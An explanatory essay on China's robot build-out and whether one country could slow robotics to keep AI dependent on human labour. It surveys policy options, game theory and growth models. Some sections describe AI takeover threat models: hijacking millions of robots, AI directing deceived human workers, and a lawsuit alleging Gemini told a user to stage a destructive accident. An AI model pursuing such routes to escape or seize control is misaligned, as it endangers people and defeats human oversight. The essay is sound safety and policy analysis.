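# China's automated factories and humanoid robots, and whether any country could slow robotics alone

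## What it would mean for a country to slow robotics for safety

Slowing robotics for safety means using law or policy to hold back the production or use of robots to reduce the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). The idea comes from people who worry that advanced AI systems could escape human control. Those systems still depend on human labour for almost everything physical, and robots that could do that labour would end the dependence.

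China makes it hard for any other country to slow robotics alone. Its factories installed 59% of the world's new industrial robots in 2025, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), a release from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade association. Its government has promoted humanoid robots since 2023. If another country slowed its own robots while China kept building, how much it lost and what it gained would depend on which machines it slowed, how it slowed them, and whether other countries did the same.

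### The machines

An industrial robot is a jointed arm, usually fixed in one place, that repeats a programmed movement, such as welding car bodies. The IFR's *Industrial Robots* uses the definition in the international standard ISO 8373: an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator, programmable in three or more axes", at work in an industrial setting. An axis is one independent direction of movement, so a machine that only slides back and forth does not count, and neither does a machine built for a single job. *Industrial robots*, from the engineering society IEEE, counts a machine as a robot rather than a single-job machine if new software can set it to a different part or process. The world's operational stock, the number of industrial robots at work at a given date, reached five million in 2025.

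Humanoid robots are shaped roughly like people, and their makers intend them to do many tasks in places built for people. In March 2025, a team of humanoids from the Chinese company UBTech lifted boxes, assembled parts and checked quality in a factory of the electric-car maker Zeekr, according to a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper by Singer and Zvenyhorodskyi (2025). Such machines are still rare and slow. According to *Embodied AI* (2026), from the China research institute MERICS, UBTech's founder rates humanoids in Chinese factories as half as efficient as human workers. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, about nine in ten of the world's total, compared with 556,000 industrial robots.

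Embodied AI, a favourite term in Chinese policy, is AI that senses and acts in the physical world through a machine. A driverless taxi is an example, though it looks nothing like a person. Its software senses the street and decides from moment to moment how to steer. Many robotics companies now want to control arms and hands in the same way, with models that take a camera image and a spoken or written instruction and produce the movement directly. A humanoid robot may use little embodied AI. MERICS points out that the robots that dance and kickbox in company videos mostly follow a script or a remote human operator. The difference matters for safety engineering because engineers could make an old-fashioned arm safe by mapping its path and caging it, as the Oxford Martin School's *AI robots can go rogue* (2026) explains, but nobody can fully map in advance what a machine will do when it chooses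 its own movements.

A lights-out factory, or dark factory, is a plant or part of a plant that runs with no workers on the production floor. The usual Chinese example is Chang'an's car factory in Chongqing, opened in 2024, where more than 2,000 robots and autonomous vehicles produce a car every minute. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) says only that the factory could in theory run without human labour. The industrial supplier Siemens, in *Lights-out factory*, expects many manufacturers of complicated products to run only certain operations this way, with people overseeing them from elsewhere.

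### Why robots matter to AI safety

Slowing robotics is one possible way to keep AI systems dependent on people, who make their chips, maintain their buildings and repair the plants that power them. In a January 2026 post, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defined a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, power supply and robots behind them, that could go on copying itself if everyone suddenly died. No such population exists today, so an AI system that killed everyone would soon shut down without repairs. Capable robots would remove that obstacle. Cotra does not consider AI's dependence on people a complete protection, since she finds it plausible that AI systems could take control of the world while still relying on people for key physical tasks. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving, in *Understanding and tracking developments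 in robotics* (2026), lists whether people could strengthen this dependence as an open research question.

### What a government could slow

The bluntest measure is to cap how many robots a country's firms may make, or its factories may install, each year. The government would have to decide which robots to count. China made about 43 industrial robots for each humanoid in 2025, so a cap on all robots would apply almost entirely to welding and assembly arms, which cannot climb a telephone pole or walk into a server room. A cap on humanoids alone would barely affect industry today.

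In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, disagree about whether slowing robotics would keep AI dependent on people. Lee expects cheap specialised machines to take over 95% to 99% of a typical job and people to do the rest, so he thinks human labour will stay essential until humanoids can fill any job. Cotra replies that specialised machines could bring about much of the reduction in how many people AI needs, a number she guesses is now in the tens of millions. Once it fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors might be enough.

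A government could forbid certain combinations of abilities instead of limiting the number of robots. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) single out robots that move about freely, have dexterous hands and carry enough computing power to run artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any intellectual task a person can. A robot that lacks one of these abilities is less dangerous; a hacked robot vacuum cleaner can do far less harm than a hacked humanoid. Vermeer and colleagues would ban armed, AGI-driven robots from all civilian settings, keep even simple robots out of places like military command centres, and otherwise let the rules vary with the setting.

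Vermeer and colleagues worry that an enemy or a rogue AI could hijack millions of robots and turn them against their owners. But the combination of abilities they would ban is also roughly what an AI system would need to replace human repair crews, so the ban would partly serve both purposes. However, a robot with no AGI on board could still take orders by radio from a data centre. Vermeer and colleagues suggest, as one possible rule, that only authorised controllers be allowed to send robots wireless signals. They also concede that manufacturers could follow the letter of a ban while evading its purpose. A reader of the newsletter Understanding AI proposed a broader ban on any robot that can do physical work only people can do now, such as mending power lines or replacing failed servers, so that computers continue to depend on people.

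Limits on unstaffed factories would regulate the plant rather than the robot. Vermeer and colleagues raise a narrow version, a ban on fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials from end to end. A wider rule could require human staff in every chip plant, power station and robot factory. But a plant could comply by employing a worker who only watches a screen, even if it would run just as well without her. To keep AI dependent on people, the rule would have to reserve some necessary step for them.

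The mildest option is for a government to withdraw its robotics subsidies, which it can do without bans or inspections. Grant-Chapman and colleagues cite a Reuters report that the Chinese government put more than $20 billion of subsidies into robotics in late 2024 and early 2025, and the city of Guangzhou began covering a fifth of the price of locally made robots as early as 2014. Withdrawing subsidies might achieve little, because Grant-Chapman and colleagues think commercial motives, such as rising wages and nearby parts suppliers, arguably matter more than policy.

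The abilities that make a robot dangerous when misused also make it useful, and Vermeer and colleagues find few, if any, ways to restrict them without harming a country's competitiveness.

### Alone, on conditions, or together

Unilateral restraint means that one state limits its own robots whatever others do. Japan would be doing this if it banned humanoids from its factories and kept the ban while China and the United States built millions. Under conditional restraint, a state limits its robots for as long as named rivals do the same. Japan might announce that its ban would lapse once Chinese output of humanoids passed a certain figure. This requires no treaty, but Japan would need a way to find out how many humanoids China was making. Under joint restraint, several states agree to accept the same limits, normally with verification, which lets each state check that the others comply.

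Detailed proposals for joint restraint exist, but they target AI rather than robotics. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains draft treaty text that would postpone superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, possibly for decades. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence to 2040. In the version in *A Short Summary of AI 2040*, countries declare their computing infrastructure, pause the training of new models, and later resume under rules that open every leading company's algorithms to view.

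These limits apply to chips and training, and the physical economy still grows quickly. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview about the scenario, describes an economy that roughly doubles each year and has paying jobs for only 8% of Americans by the mid-2030s. That is hard to picture without a great many robots. Someone could therefore favour joint restraint on AI and oppose any restraint on robots.

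### The security dilemma

Governments would make these choices under what international relations scholars call the security dilemma, in which a step one state takes for its own safety makes another less safe. Suppose two neighbours, A and B, distrust each other. A's workforce is shrinking, so A fills its truck and drone plants with robots to keep its army supplied. B cannot be sure of A's intentions. It sees plants that could make weapons day and night without taking anyone from the army, so it automates its own. A responds by ordering more robots. Neither wanted a war, but both have spent heavily and each now faces a better-armed neighbour.

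Robert Jervis, in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978), used a simple game, the prisoner's dilemma, to work out when states can escape this problem. In a version for robots, each country either restrains its robots or builds them. The invented scores below show how well each country does. A's score comes first, and 4 is the best.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
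| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A gains a point by building whatever B does, and the same holds for B, so both build and end with 2 points each when they could have had 3. Jervis argued that cooperation is more likely when a state that holds back alone loses little and its rival gains little, when mutual restraint is worth a lot and mutual competition hurts a lot, and when each side expects the other to cooperate. Rosato (2026) is more pessimistic, arguing in *Competition Under the Security Dilemma* that great powers always face the dilemma and that it almost always drives them to compete.

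The danger from AI changes the scores, and how it changes them depends on where the danger arises. Suppose each country's robots add their own share of risk, and each share lowers both countries' scores by *h* points. If B builds, A scores 2 − 2*h* by building too and 1 − *h* by holding back. A therefore does better by holding back if *h* is greater than 1, even if it does so alone.

Suppose that robots in one country are enough to free AI from human labour everywhere, and that this takes *H* points from both countries. If B builds, the harm comes whatever A does. A then scores 2 − *H* by building and 1 − *H* by holding back, so it does better by building however large *H* is. If B holds back, A scores 4 − *H* by building and 3 by holding back, so it does better by holding back when *H* is greater than 1. The real world probably lies somewhere between the two cases, and the game leaves out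 time: a large robot maker that held back alone might at least delay the harm. The closer the world is to the case where one country's robots are enough, the weaker the argument for unilateral restraint, and the more reason a worried government has to seek conditional or joint restraint.

### Where the views part

Some people concerned about AI safety want to slow robotics so that AI systems continue to depend on people for physical work. Others argue that a country that slowed alone would lose economic and military ground. Damon Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, warns that if the United States gave up the technology and China did not, China would soon have "a vastly larger industrial base". A third group thinks limits make sense only if the main robot-making countries accept them together.

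Much of the disagreement is about facts. Cotra thinks self-sufficient AI will more likely than not arrive within ten years, while Lee's median estimate is fifty years. If Lee is right, a country that slowed its robots now could bear losses for decades before it gained any safety. The size of those losses depends on how close Chinese factories are to running without people, and on how easily a plant that makes cars or phones can switch to making weapons. Some states have given up a technology alone before, and their experience is evidence of what a country loses by doing so. China might also slow down for its own reasons, such as fear of unemployment, and then a rival would lose less by slowing too.

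Limits would also need someone to enforce them. Chinese robot makers still buy some high-end parts from Europe and Japan, so governments there may be able to influence how fast China builds robots. An agreement would need inspectors who could tell a permitted robot from a forbidden one, and Vermeer and colleagues fear that the number of robots would outgrow any inspection system.

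## The case for slowing robots

The safety case for slowing robots starts from the fact that AI systems cannot yet keep themselves running. It has four steps:

1. An AI system that turned on people would still need electricity, replacement chips and repairs.
2. People now do almost all the physical work that provides these.
3. General-purpose robots, in large enough numbers, could do that work instead.
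4. Delaying those robots therefore preserves a check on AI and gives safety researchers more time.

Coefficient Giving and Cotra both support the first three steps, but neither goes on to recommend slowing robots.

The first step covers more than repairs. Cotra points out that to grow, AI systems would also have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips and build new data centres to hold them.

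Lee, who doubts that AI will take over, gives some of the best evidence for the second step. Much of this work is scattered. If a resource comes from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do what a machine cannot. Much of the work also depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the plants. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on much of that knowledge by then, because automating the work is profitable, and that a capable enough AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

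The third step draws on three milestones that Cotra describes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence. An industry reaches adequacy when machines could produce at least some output without people. It reaches parity when losing the AI would slow it more than losing the people, and supremacy when output would rise if the people left. Cotra expects AI research to pass all three first. The resulting systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need, so automating the production of AI would mainly require installing it in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate. If she is right, the supply of robot bodies will be one of the last constraints on AI, which is a reason to limit that supply.

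Human soldiers and workers are also a check on other humans. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot safety laboratory called Convergent Robotics, point out that a coup now needs the cooperation of thousands of people, and that an automated army could cut that number to a few commanders. They also worry that dependence on robots would be hard to reverse, because companies have already rebuilt warehouses and ports around machines, and people who stop doing a job forget how to do it. That is a reason to slow robots early, before a country has reorganised around them.

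### One software update away

Vermeer and colleagues worry more about who controls the robots than about who maintains the AI. They fear a mass hijacking, which would require new software but no change to the robots' bodies. One flaw shared by millions of machines could be enough. They note that the world's drones, driverless vehicles and mobile robots already far outnumber the American government's civilian and military staff.

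Their most detailed scenario is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Drones and driverless vehicles carry explosives to the hundreds of oil and gas tanks nearby. Other vehicles block the roads so that ambulances can't get through, and driverless locomotives block the railway. About a million people live or work in the danger area, and the attack disrupts a third of US container shipping capacity. Repairs could be slow, because robots may have replaced many of the people who knew how to do the work.

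Vermeer and colleagues arrange the defences as a pyramid with three layers. The bottom layer is safe design: a robot that malfunctions should, for example, move to a corner or the roadside and wait for someone to collect it. Security forms the middle layer, and covers both hacking and physical tampering. At the top are law and regulation, from liability for manufacturers to outright bans on the most dangerous uses. The paper also gives sample rules for mobile robots, including these:

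| Sample rule | Purpose |
|---|---|
| Keep AGI out of robot controllers and use narrow AI built for the task | Prevent behaviour outside the robot's job |
| Forbid AGI to write or install controllers without human approval | Stop an AI system from reprogramming robots |
| Allow software updates only by wire, at authorised charging stations | Block hijacking and avoid faulty updates in mid-task |
| Limit speed, force and range of motion | Prevent injuries, such as a care robot pinching a patient |
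| Require receivers that obey keep-away signals | Keep robots clear of aircraft, refineries and fuel tanks |
| Require safe-shutdown modes | Steer a failing robot away from people first, then from vital infrastructure |

Most of these rules would do little to keep AI dependent on people. A slow robot with a gentle grip, a narrow controller and wired updates might still be able to replace a failed server. Hijacking would be harder if every robot followed the rules, but companies could still build as many robots as they liked. Someone who accepts the four-step argument needs a limit on what robots can do or how many there are.

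The rules also conflict with each other. Blocking most wireless signals would keep hijackers out, but Vermeer and colleagues also want people to be able to steer or shut down a robot remotely over an encrypted channel. That channel would be an obvious target for the capable hackers they fear.

Almost any restriction has an economic cost, so Vermeer and colleagues look for abilities that a robot can lose without becoming less useful. They recommend giving a robot only the abilities its job requires. A machine that never handles anything should have no hands, and one that needs little computing power should not carry a powerful computer. The economic cost would be lowest for machines with one fixed job and highest for humanoids, whose makers promise that a single machine will do many jobs, including some nobody has planned yet.

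Vermeer and colleagues want regulators to start now, while designs and standards are still easy to change, but they do not ask for a general slowdown. They also want the United States to protect its own robot industry against China's.

### Limiting the AI instead

Some of the best-known proposals for restraint do not target robots. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) wants governments to block AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence. A chess program would be allowed because it is highly intelligent but not general. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks this combination would let machines replace people wholesale. He proposes hard caps on the computing power used to train and run AI, strict liability for developers who combine the three properties, and lighter rules for limited systems, which he calls Tool AI. Governments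 could enforce the caps because only a handful of companies make the specialised chips.

Robots run by narrow software could multiply under this plan. If it worked, the world would have robots but no AI able to turn them against people. Aguirre expects superhuman AI to be uncontrollable by nature, so a shortage of robots would offer little protection if the plan failed. Politicians have also targeted AI first. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Senator Sanders announced legislation in September 2026 to permanently ban superintelligence and renewed his call for a pause in advanced AI development.

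Limits on robots could still serve as a backup, partly because a cap on computing power low enough to stop the next leading AI model might barely affect robot training. Coefficient Giving cites a finding by the research group Epoch AI that the largest models for handling objects train on about 1% of the computing power that leading AI models use. Robot developers are short of data, and a cap could affect them more if they start to produce most of it in large computer simulations.

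Most proposals that address robots stop short of limiting their number. A resolution in San Mateo County, California, would set up permits for commercial humanoids. The official behind it told KQED, a public broadcaster, that the permits would help the county track the machines and judge risks such as job losses and fires. *Embodied AI: Emerging Risks and Opportunities for Policy Action* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) recommends mandatory testing, certification and clearer liability. The Physical AI Safety Institute's *The Case for Physical AI Safety* (2026) asks for more research into how to interpret and control the models that run robots. A country could adopt all of these proposals and still build enough robots to replace the people AI depends on.

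### Could AI use people instead?

An AI system would not need robots if it could get people to work for it. Millions of people already maintain power stations, chip plants and data centres for a wage, and few of them could tell if their work had begun to serve an AI system's plans. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI to direct human workers before it directs robots. This is the first of three stages in what they call an industrial explosion, the rapid growth in physical output that would follow once robots could build more robots and factories without human labour. Lee accepts that an AI system could in theory run a whole society through people who wear cameras and take orders through earpieces, a decade or more before robots could do everything people do, but he hopes that people would refuse.

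An AI system may also get human help through deception. The Physical AI Safety Institute describes a lawsuit over Google's chatbot Gemini, which allegedly told a user to go to a storage unit at Miami International Airport and stage an accident that would destroy a truck, its records and any witnesses. The user gave up waiting for the truck and went home. The institute cites the case as an example of how needing human help can stop an AI system from doing harm. But if the allegation is true, the user was willing to wait for the truck, so luck prevented the harm at least as much as human judgement did.

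The best reply is that one deluded person may be enough for one attack, but keeping the chip industry running takes a great many people for years. Those people can notice that something is wrong, talk to each other, strike or go to the police. Lee thinks even a heavily automated AI civilisation would need far more than thousands of people, because the remaining jobs would be spread across the world. The need for human labour is therefore a much better safeguard against an AI system permanently doing without people than against one causing a single disaster.

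Slowing robotics is a weaker safeguard against an AI system that wants to rule people and keep them working. Human rulers have always depended on farmers and soldiers, and many have stayed in power for decades. In Cotra's scenario, an AI takes over while still relying on human labour. Slower robots would not prevent this, although they would give the AI a reason to keep people alive.

A slowdown aimed at general-purpose robots could also miss dangers from more specialised machines. Coefficient Giving warns that machines far short of a robot army, such as one that could assassinate world leaders or run a biological laboratory unattended, might be catastrophic. Cotra adds that a superintelligent AI might skip ordinary robots by directing laboratory research to produce tiny self-replicating machines, perhaps partly biological. Lee agrees that a smart enough AI would probably find some way to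 manage without people, but thinks this could take decades.

The forum essay *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* describes a less exotic scenario, in which an AI system takes over a country, builds robots to maintain itself, and only then releases biological weapons. Slowing robotics would delay the building of those robots and give people in other countries time to react to the takeover.

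### Would the robots arrive later, but faster?

A halt in robot production would not stop AI from improving. When the halt ended, better AI could design robots and organise factories more quickly, and robot numbers might catch up.

A worldwide halt delays robotics by less than the length of the halt if robot numbers can grow faster afterwards than they did before. Suppose the number of capable robots doubles every year and a halt freezes it for five years, so the world misses five doublings. Suppose also that, with or without the halt, AI improves enough in those five years for robot numbers to double every six months. Making up the five doublings then takes two and a half years, so the halt delays every later milestone by that long instead of by five years. If numbers could double every month, the delay would be only five months. In general, a halt of *P* years gains *P* × *T*₂/*T*₁ years,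 where *T*₁ is the doubling time before the better AI arrives and *T*₂ is the doubling time afterwards.

The delay never becomes negative in this calculation, but a faster build-out could still be worse. Legislators, workers and inspectors would have less time to adjust, and engineers would have less experience with how robots fail. The AI controlling the new robots would also be more capable than the AI that would have controlled robots built earlier.

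But without a halt, millions of robots might already be at work, and open to hijacking, when a dangerous AI appeared. If there were few robots, the AI would have to get factories built first, which would give people a chance to notice and stop it. Forethought, the research organisation that published Davidson and Hadshar's work, similarly argues in its newsletter that many routes to an AI takeover depend on new physical infrastructure, so a faster industrial explosion would, other things equal, let AI overthrow humanity sooner.

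The value of a halt therefore depends on when it ends. Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to begin only after an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, and to proceed more slowly at first. A halt would gain little if it ended just as AI became able to run factories. Extending it through that period would gain more but would be harder, since robots would then be at their most profitable.

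Slowing robotics would help only if people used the extra time to make robots safer. The Physical AI Safety Institute counts more than $18.7 billion raised by companies that build humanoids or general-purpose robot models, and estimates that dedicated funding for the safety of those models is close to zero. Alt and colleagues want to test real robots because they expect advanced models to recognise a simulation and behave differently in it. A ban on all advanced robots would therefore hinder some of the safety work it was meant to allow. A cap on mass production would hinder that work less, since a laboratory needs only a few robots.

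### Are robots slow enough already?

Lee's forecasts suggest that governments don't need to slow robotics. He puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within twenty years below 10%, and the chance that it never arrives at 10% or 20%. Even after someone builds a humanoid with all the abilities of a person, he expects it to take another ten to twenty years to produce 100 million to a billion cheap, repairable copies.

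Lee's reasons are practical. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. Human hands, by contrast, have a fine sense of touch and skin that heals. Lee also points to Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. They worked well six years ago, and he expected them to be everywhere soon. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots are still not everywhere.

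Lee also doubts a takeover for a reason unrelated to robots. In a 2024 essay, *Predictions of AI doom are too much like Hollywood movie plots*, he argued that there will be many powerful AI systems, so people could use some to defend themselves against others. He also expected people to keep the big decisions and leave only the details to machines. The first argument is weaker if the systems share flaws. For example, robots from one maker offer little protection against each other if the same hack works on all of them.

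Cotra thinks robots are held back mainly by their software rather than their bodies, and software can improve quickly. She doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years once the abilities exist. Her view weakens Lee's hope that the delay will happen without intervention. It also challenges supporters of a slowdown, because she doubts that regulation would cause a long delay. They can answer that she is describing an industry with few rules, and that a law written to limit robots would be a stronger barrier than any that AI companies face now.

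A government that cannot tell whether Cotra or Lee is right about the timing could prepare limits now and apply them only when robots improve. Lee says that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong. Cotra wants someone to work out how many people AI still needs and to track how fast that number falls. Limits tied to such measures would do little harm if progress stayed slow. They would have to take effect early, though, because a limit on new robots would not affect those already at work.

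## The case that slowing alone would hand the advantage to a rival

A government that limited robots early would have to act before it knew whether its rivals would follow. People who object to this expect robots to become able to build more robots, though few claim that today's robots are worth a great deal to a country. An economy could then grow many times faster than any has before, and a country that stayed out for a few years would face a far larger rival. 80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, an interview with a researcher whose ideas have influenced the heads of AI companies, describes how a country that delays could face rivals with economies 10, 100 and then 1,000 times the size of its own.

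Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, published a calculation in August 2026 that quantifies this argument. He estimates how fast physical production could grow if AGI arrived and could control robots, but no other new technology appeared.

### Binder's calculation

An input-output table records what every industry buys from every other. For example, the entries for aluminium smelting show how much electricity, ore and machining go into a given amount of aluminium. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his prediction was off by a couple of percentage points. Binder combines the American government's tables for 2017, which cover 402 industries, with tables of the machines and buildings each industry holds.

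Labour limits growth today because nobody can manufacture workers. If a country doubled its factories, it would have no one to staff the new ones. Americans therefore consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If robots and computers could do the work, factories could make more workers, and a country could put far more of its output into growth.

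The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy can expand. In an invented economy that makes only machines, $100 worth of machines produces $100 worth of new machines a year. Of these, $30 worth go into running the plants and $10 worth replace machines that wear out. The other $60 worth add to the stock, so the economy grows at a rate of 60% a year and doubles in about 14 months.

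Real industries need each other's products in particular proportions, so the full calculation uses matrices. Let *x* be the list of every industry's output. For each unit of output, *A* gives the materials and services used up, *D* the equipment that needs replacing, and *B* the machines and buildings an industry must have. If people consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate *g*, then

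*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*

The last term is the new capital that growth requires. Only one value of *g* allows positive output in every industry, which is the maximum growth rate. An economy growing this fast would produce mostly machinery, metals, energy and buildings.

Binder counts robots and computers as extra equipment and prices a robot body at $30,000. If it works around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour, it pays for itself in about six weeks. His technical account, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, also allows for costlier mining and the months needed to construct buildings. With these included, output doubles in 1.2 years if factories run about as hard as they could in an emergency, and in nine months if they never stop. Binder summarises this as doubling roughly every year. If half of output went to consumption, doubling would take 20 months.

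These figures are for American production methods. Binder found similar rates for other rich countries but no reliable data for China. He expects China would grow somewhat faster because its economy relies more on labour.

He concludes that a country acting alone would mostly move the growth elsewhere. If one American state banned the robots, companies would build in a neighboring one. For the same reason, he warns that China would far outgrow an America without robots, and he thinks America would always be tempted to lift its ban. He adds that even a joint American and Chinese ban would fail unless every other country kept to it.

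### What a head start is worth

Suppose two economies start at the same size and double every *T* years once robots can build robots, but one begins *d* years late. The leader has doubled *d*/*T* more times, so it is 2^(*d*/*T*) times as large. In Binder's example, doubling takes one year, so a two-year head start makes the leader four times as large. If doubling takes 20 months, the same head start makes it about 2.3 times as large. Starting size matters too. If output doubled yearly, a country that began twice as large as its rival but waited two years would end up half as large.

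A pause would set a country back much less today than it would once robots build robots. At the rate the IFR reports, a two-year halt in the United States would forgo about 77,000 industrial robots, or 1.5% of the world's stock. Because people build those robots, the country could make up the difference by ordering extra ones later. Once robots build robots, a country that paused would also lose every machine that the missing robots would have helped to make.

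Forecasts of growth under AGI vary widely. Dorrell's *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?* describes a Silicon Valley vision of 20% to 30% a year. RAND simulations for 2025 to 2045 suggest that embracing AI agents could add 3.8 percentage points to growth. The table applies the head-start formula to each forecast, ignoring any ordinary growth the waiting country would still have.

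| Growth assumed | Doubling time | Leader's size after a two-year head start | After a five-year head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binder, all output reinvested | 1 year | 4 times | 32 times |
| Binder, half reinvested | 20 months | 2.3 times | 8 times |
| 30% a year, from Dorrell | 2.6 years | 1.7 times | 3.7 times |
| 3.8 extra points a year, from RAND | 19 years | 1.08 times | 1.2 times |

A two-year delay would be expensive but hardly decisive if RAND's figure is right. If Binder's is right, the delay could determine which country is stronger for as long as both grow at the same rate.

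Even on Binder's figures, the gap would take years to open. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, he models the change from today's economy, which makes too few machines and too little metal to grow at full speed. He measures progress by energy output, because everything else needs energy and energy output is slow to expand. If half of output is reinvested and new capital takes six months to come into use, energy output takes 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. When the leader had quadrupled its energy output, a country on the same path but two years behind would have a little more than doubled its own, so the leader would be less than twice as large. The full gap would appear only once both economies were growing at top speed.

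A country that waited would therefore have time to see its rival pulling ahead, but to close the gap it would have to grow faster than its rival had.

### Growth that speeds up

Binder holds technology fixed, but Davidson and Hadshar, in what they call a rough research note, expect an industrial explosion to accelerate through three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers. They guess that workers could become twice as productive, that firms could be three times as well run, and that the number of manual workers could double as office workers lose their jobs. Together, these changes would raise physical output about tenfold.

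This stage needs no new robots, so a country that slowed only robotics could still take part in it, and would lose less than if it limited AI. The biggest gains would probably go to countries that already have many factories and manual workers, as China does.

In the second stage, robot factories build more robot factories. No single robot has to copy itself, as long as the machines can together make more of themselves. Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the number of robots would at first double in about a year, whereas the latest doubling took six years. After one to five doublings, experience with making robots might cut their cost enough to double the growth rate.

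In the final stage, very small machines build things much as living cells do. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate the maximum growth rate. Fruit flies can double in number within days, and rats in about six weeks. If output ever doubled monthly, a six-month delay would leave a country with 1/64 of its rival's output.

Davidson points out in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) that two countries growing at the same steady rate keep the same relative size. But if growth speeds up as an economy expands, the country with the head start grows faster than the follower, and the ratio between them widens until the leader produces nearly everything.

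Davidson then raises several objections and finds one fairly convincing, that followers can copy the leader. They can buy its new robots and take them apart instead of inventing their own. He thinks a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world only if it made a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. A country that had slowed robotics for safety might also catch up by copying, though it would need time to build the factories, and a hostile leader would try to keep its best machines at home.

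In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) tested when a head start in AGI fades and when it compounds. He ran thousands of 20-year simulations of a leader and a follower, with widely varying assumptions about how fast technology spreads, how much AI learns from use and how much income goes into new hardware. The follower caught up in about a fifth of the runs. In the others the gap kept growing, and in 39% to 62% of all runs, depending mainly on the length of the head start, the leader became at least a hundred times richer than the follower.

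Of these extreme gaps, 96% came from runs in which better AI directly speeds up the development of still better AI. The other 4% came from a leader reinvesting its income in hardware, which in this model mostly means chips and data centres. In the runs where the gap grew but stayed below a hundredfold, the leader was on average about 30% richer after 20 years. A country that kept up in AI but held back on robots may therefore have less to fear than the most dramatic forecasts suggest.

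Sytsma's percentages depend partly on the ranges he chose. For the strength of AI's self-improvement, he treated every value from −0.3 to 0.5 as equally likely, so more than 60% of the runs had some self-improvement from the start. He also assumed that people keep control of their AI systems, which leaves out the danger a slowdown is supposed to reduce.

His results on timing count against waiting to respond. He tested responses that began once the leader was five times richer than the follower, such as tight controls on computer chips. When AI was improving itself, even the strongest response prevented a hundredfold gap in only 12% of cases. Responses worked much better when the gap came from investment alone.

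### Would authoritarian states have an edge?

In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, a Forethought podcast from January 2026, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill argue that authoritarian regimes might have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion. They discuss whether such a regime could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. If it could, a democracy that led in AI but restricted its robots would be slowing down where it was already weaker. Davidson and MacAskill also suggest that having twice a rival's GDP could be worth 30 years of technological advantage, enough for military dominance.

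A government without voters may have an advantage because it can hold down consumption and invest more. In Binder's example, two countries have the same size and technology, but one reinvests everything and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces twice as much as the second. But this applies to economies already growing at full speed. In his model of the transition, saving more than about 70% of output brings no extra growth, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. Raising the saving rate from 50% to the maximum would bring the first doubling of energy output forward by only two or three months.

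An authoritarian government may also find it easier to build. Shulman notes that rich countries often restrict new homes, factories and power plants, while cities in China and Dubai go up quickly. He doubts that such restrictions would hold once building became profitable enough. Binder similarly expects competition to push most countries and companies to invest heavily, whoever governs them.

China entered the top ten of the Global Innovation Index in 2025, ahead of France, Germany and Japan, according to Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025). That record weakens an older reason for discounting authoritarian states, which was that they seemed bad at innovation.

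Davidson calculates that the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so if democracies formed a trading bloc, it would begin well ahead of China. An American slowdown would set the bloc back less if the allies kept building. In a November 2026 episode announced in Forethought's *ForeWord*, Davidson and Avi Parrack discuss whether America's lead in rocket launches, which could reach 99% of world capacity, might make up for China pulling ahead on Earth.

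### Doubts about the growth forecast

Most economists expect far less from AI. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate, estimated that it would add about 1% to American GDP over a decade. Binder objects that this estimate in effect assumes AI will stay as capable as it was in 2023. He accepts two arguments for slow growth, that services such as childcare will become relatively expensive and that new ideas may become harder to find. But he says neither prevents factories from making more factories. His calculation covers physical goods and assumes no new ideas.

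He also accepts that companies may take years to adopt AGI, but he argues that the resulting delay to the explosion would be much smaller than the uncertainty over when AGI will arrive.

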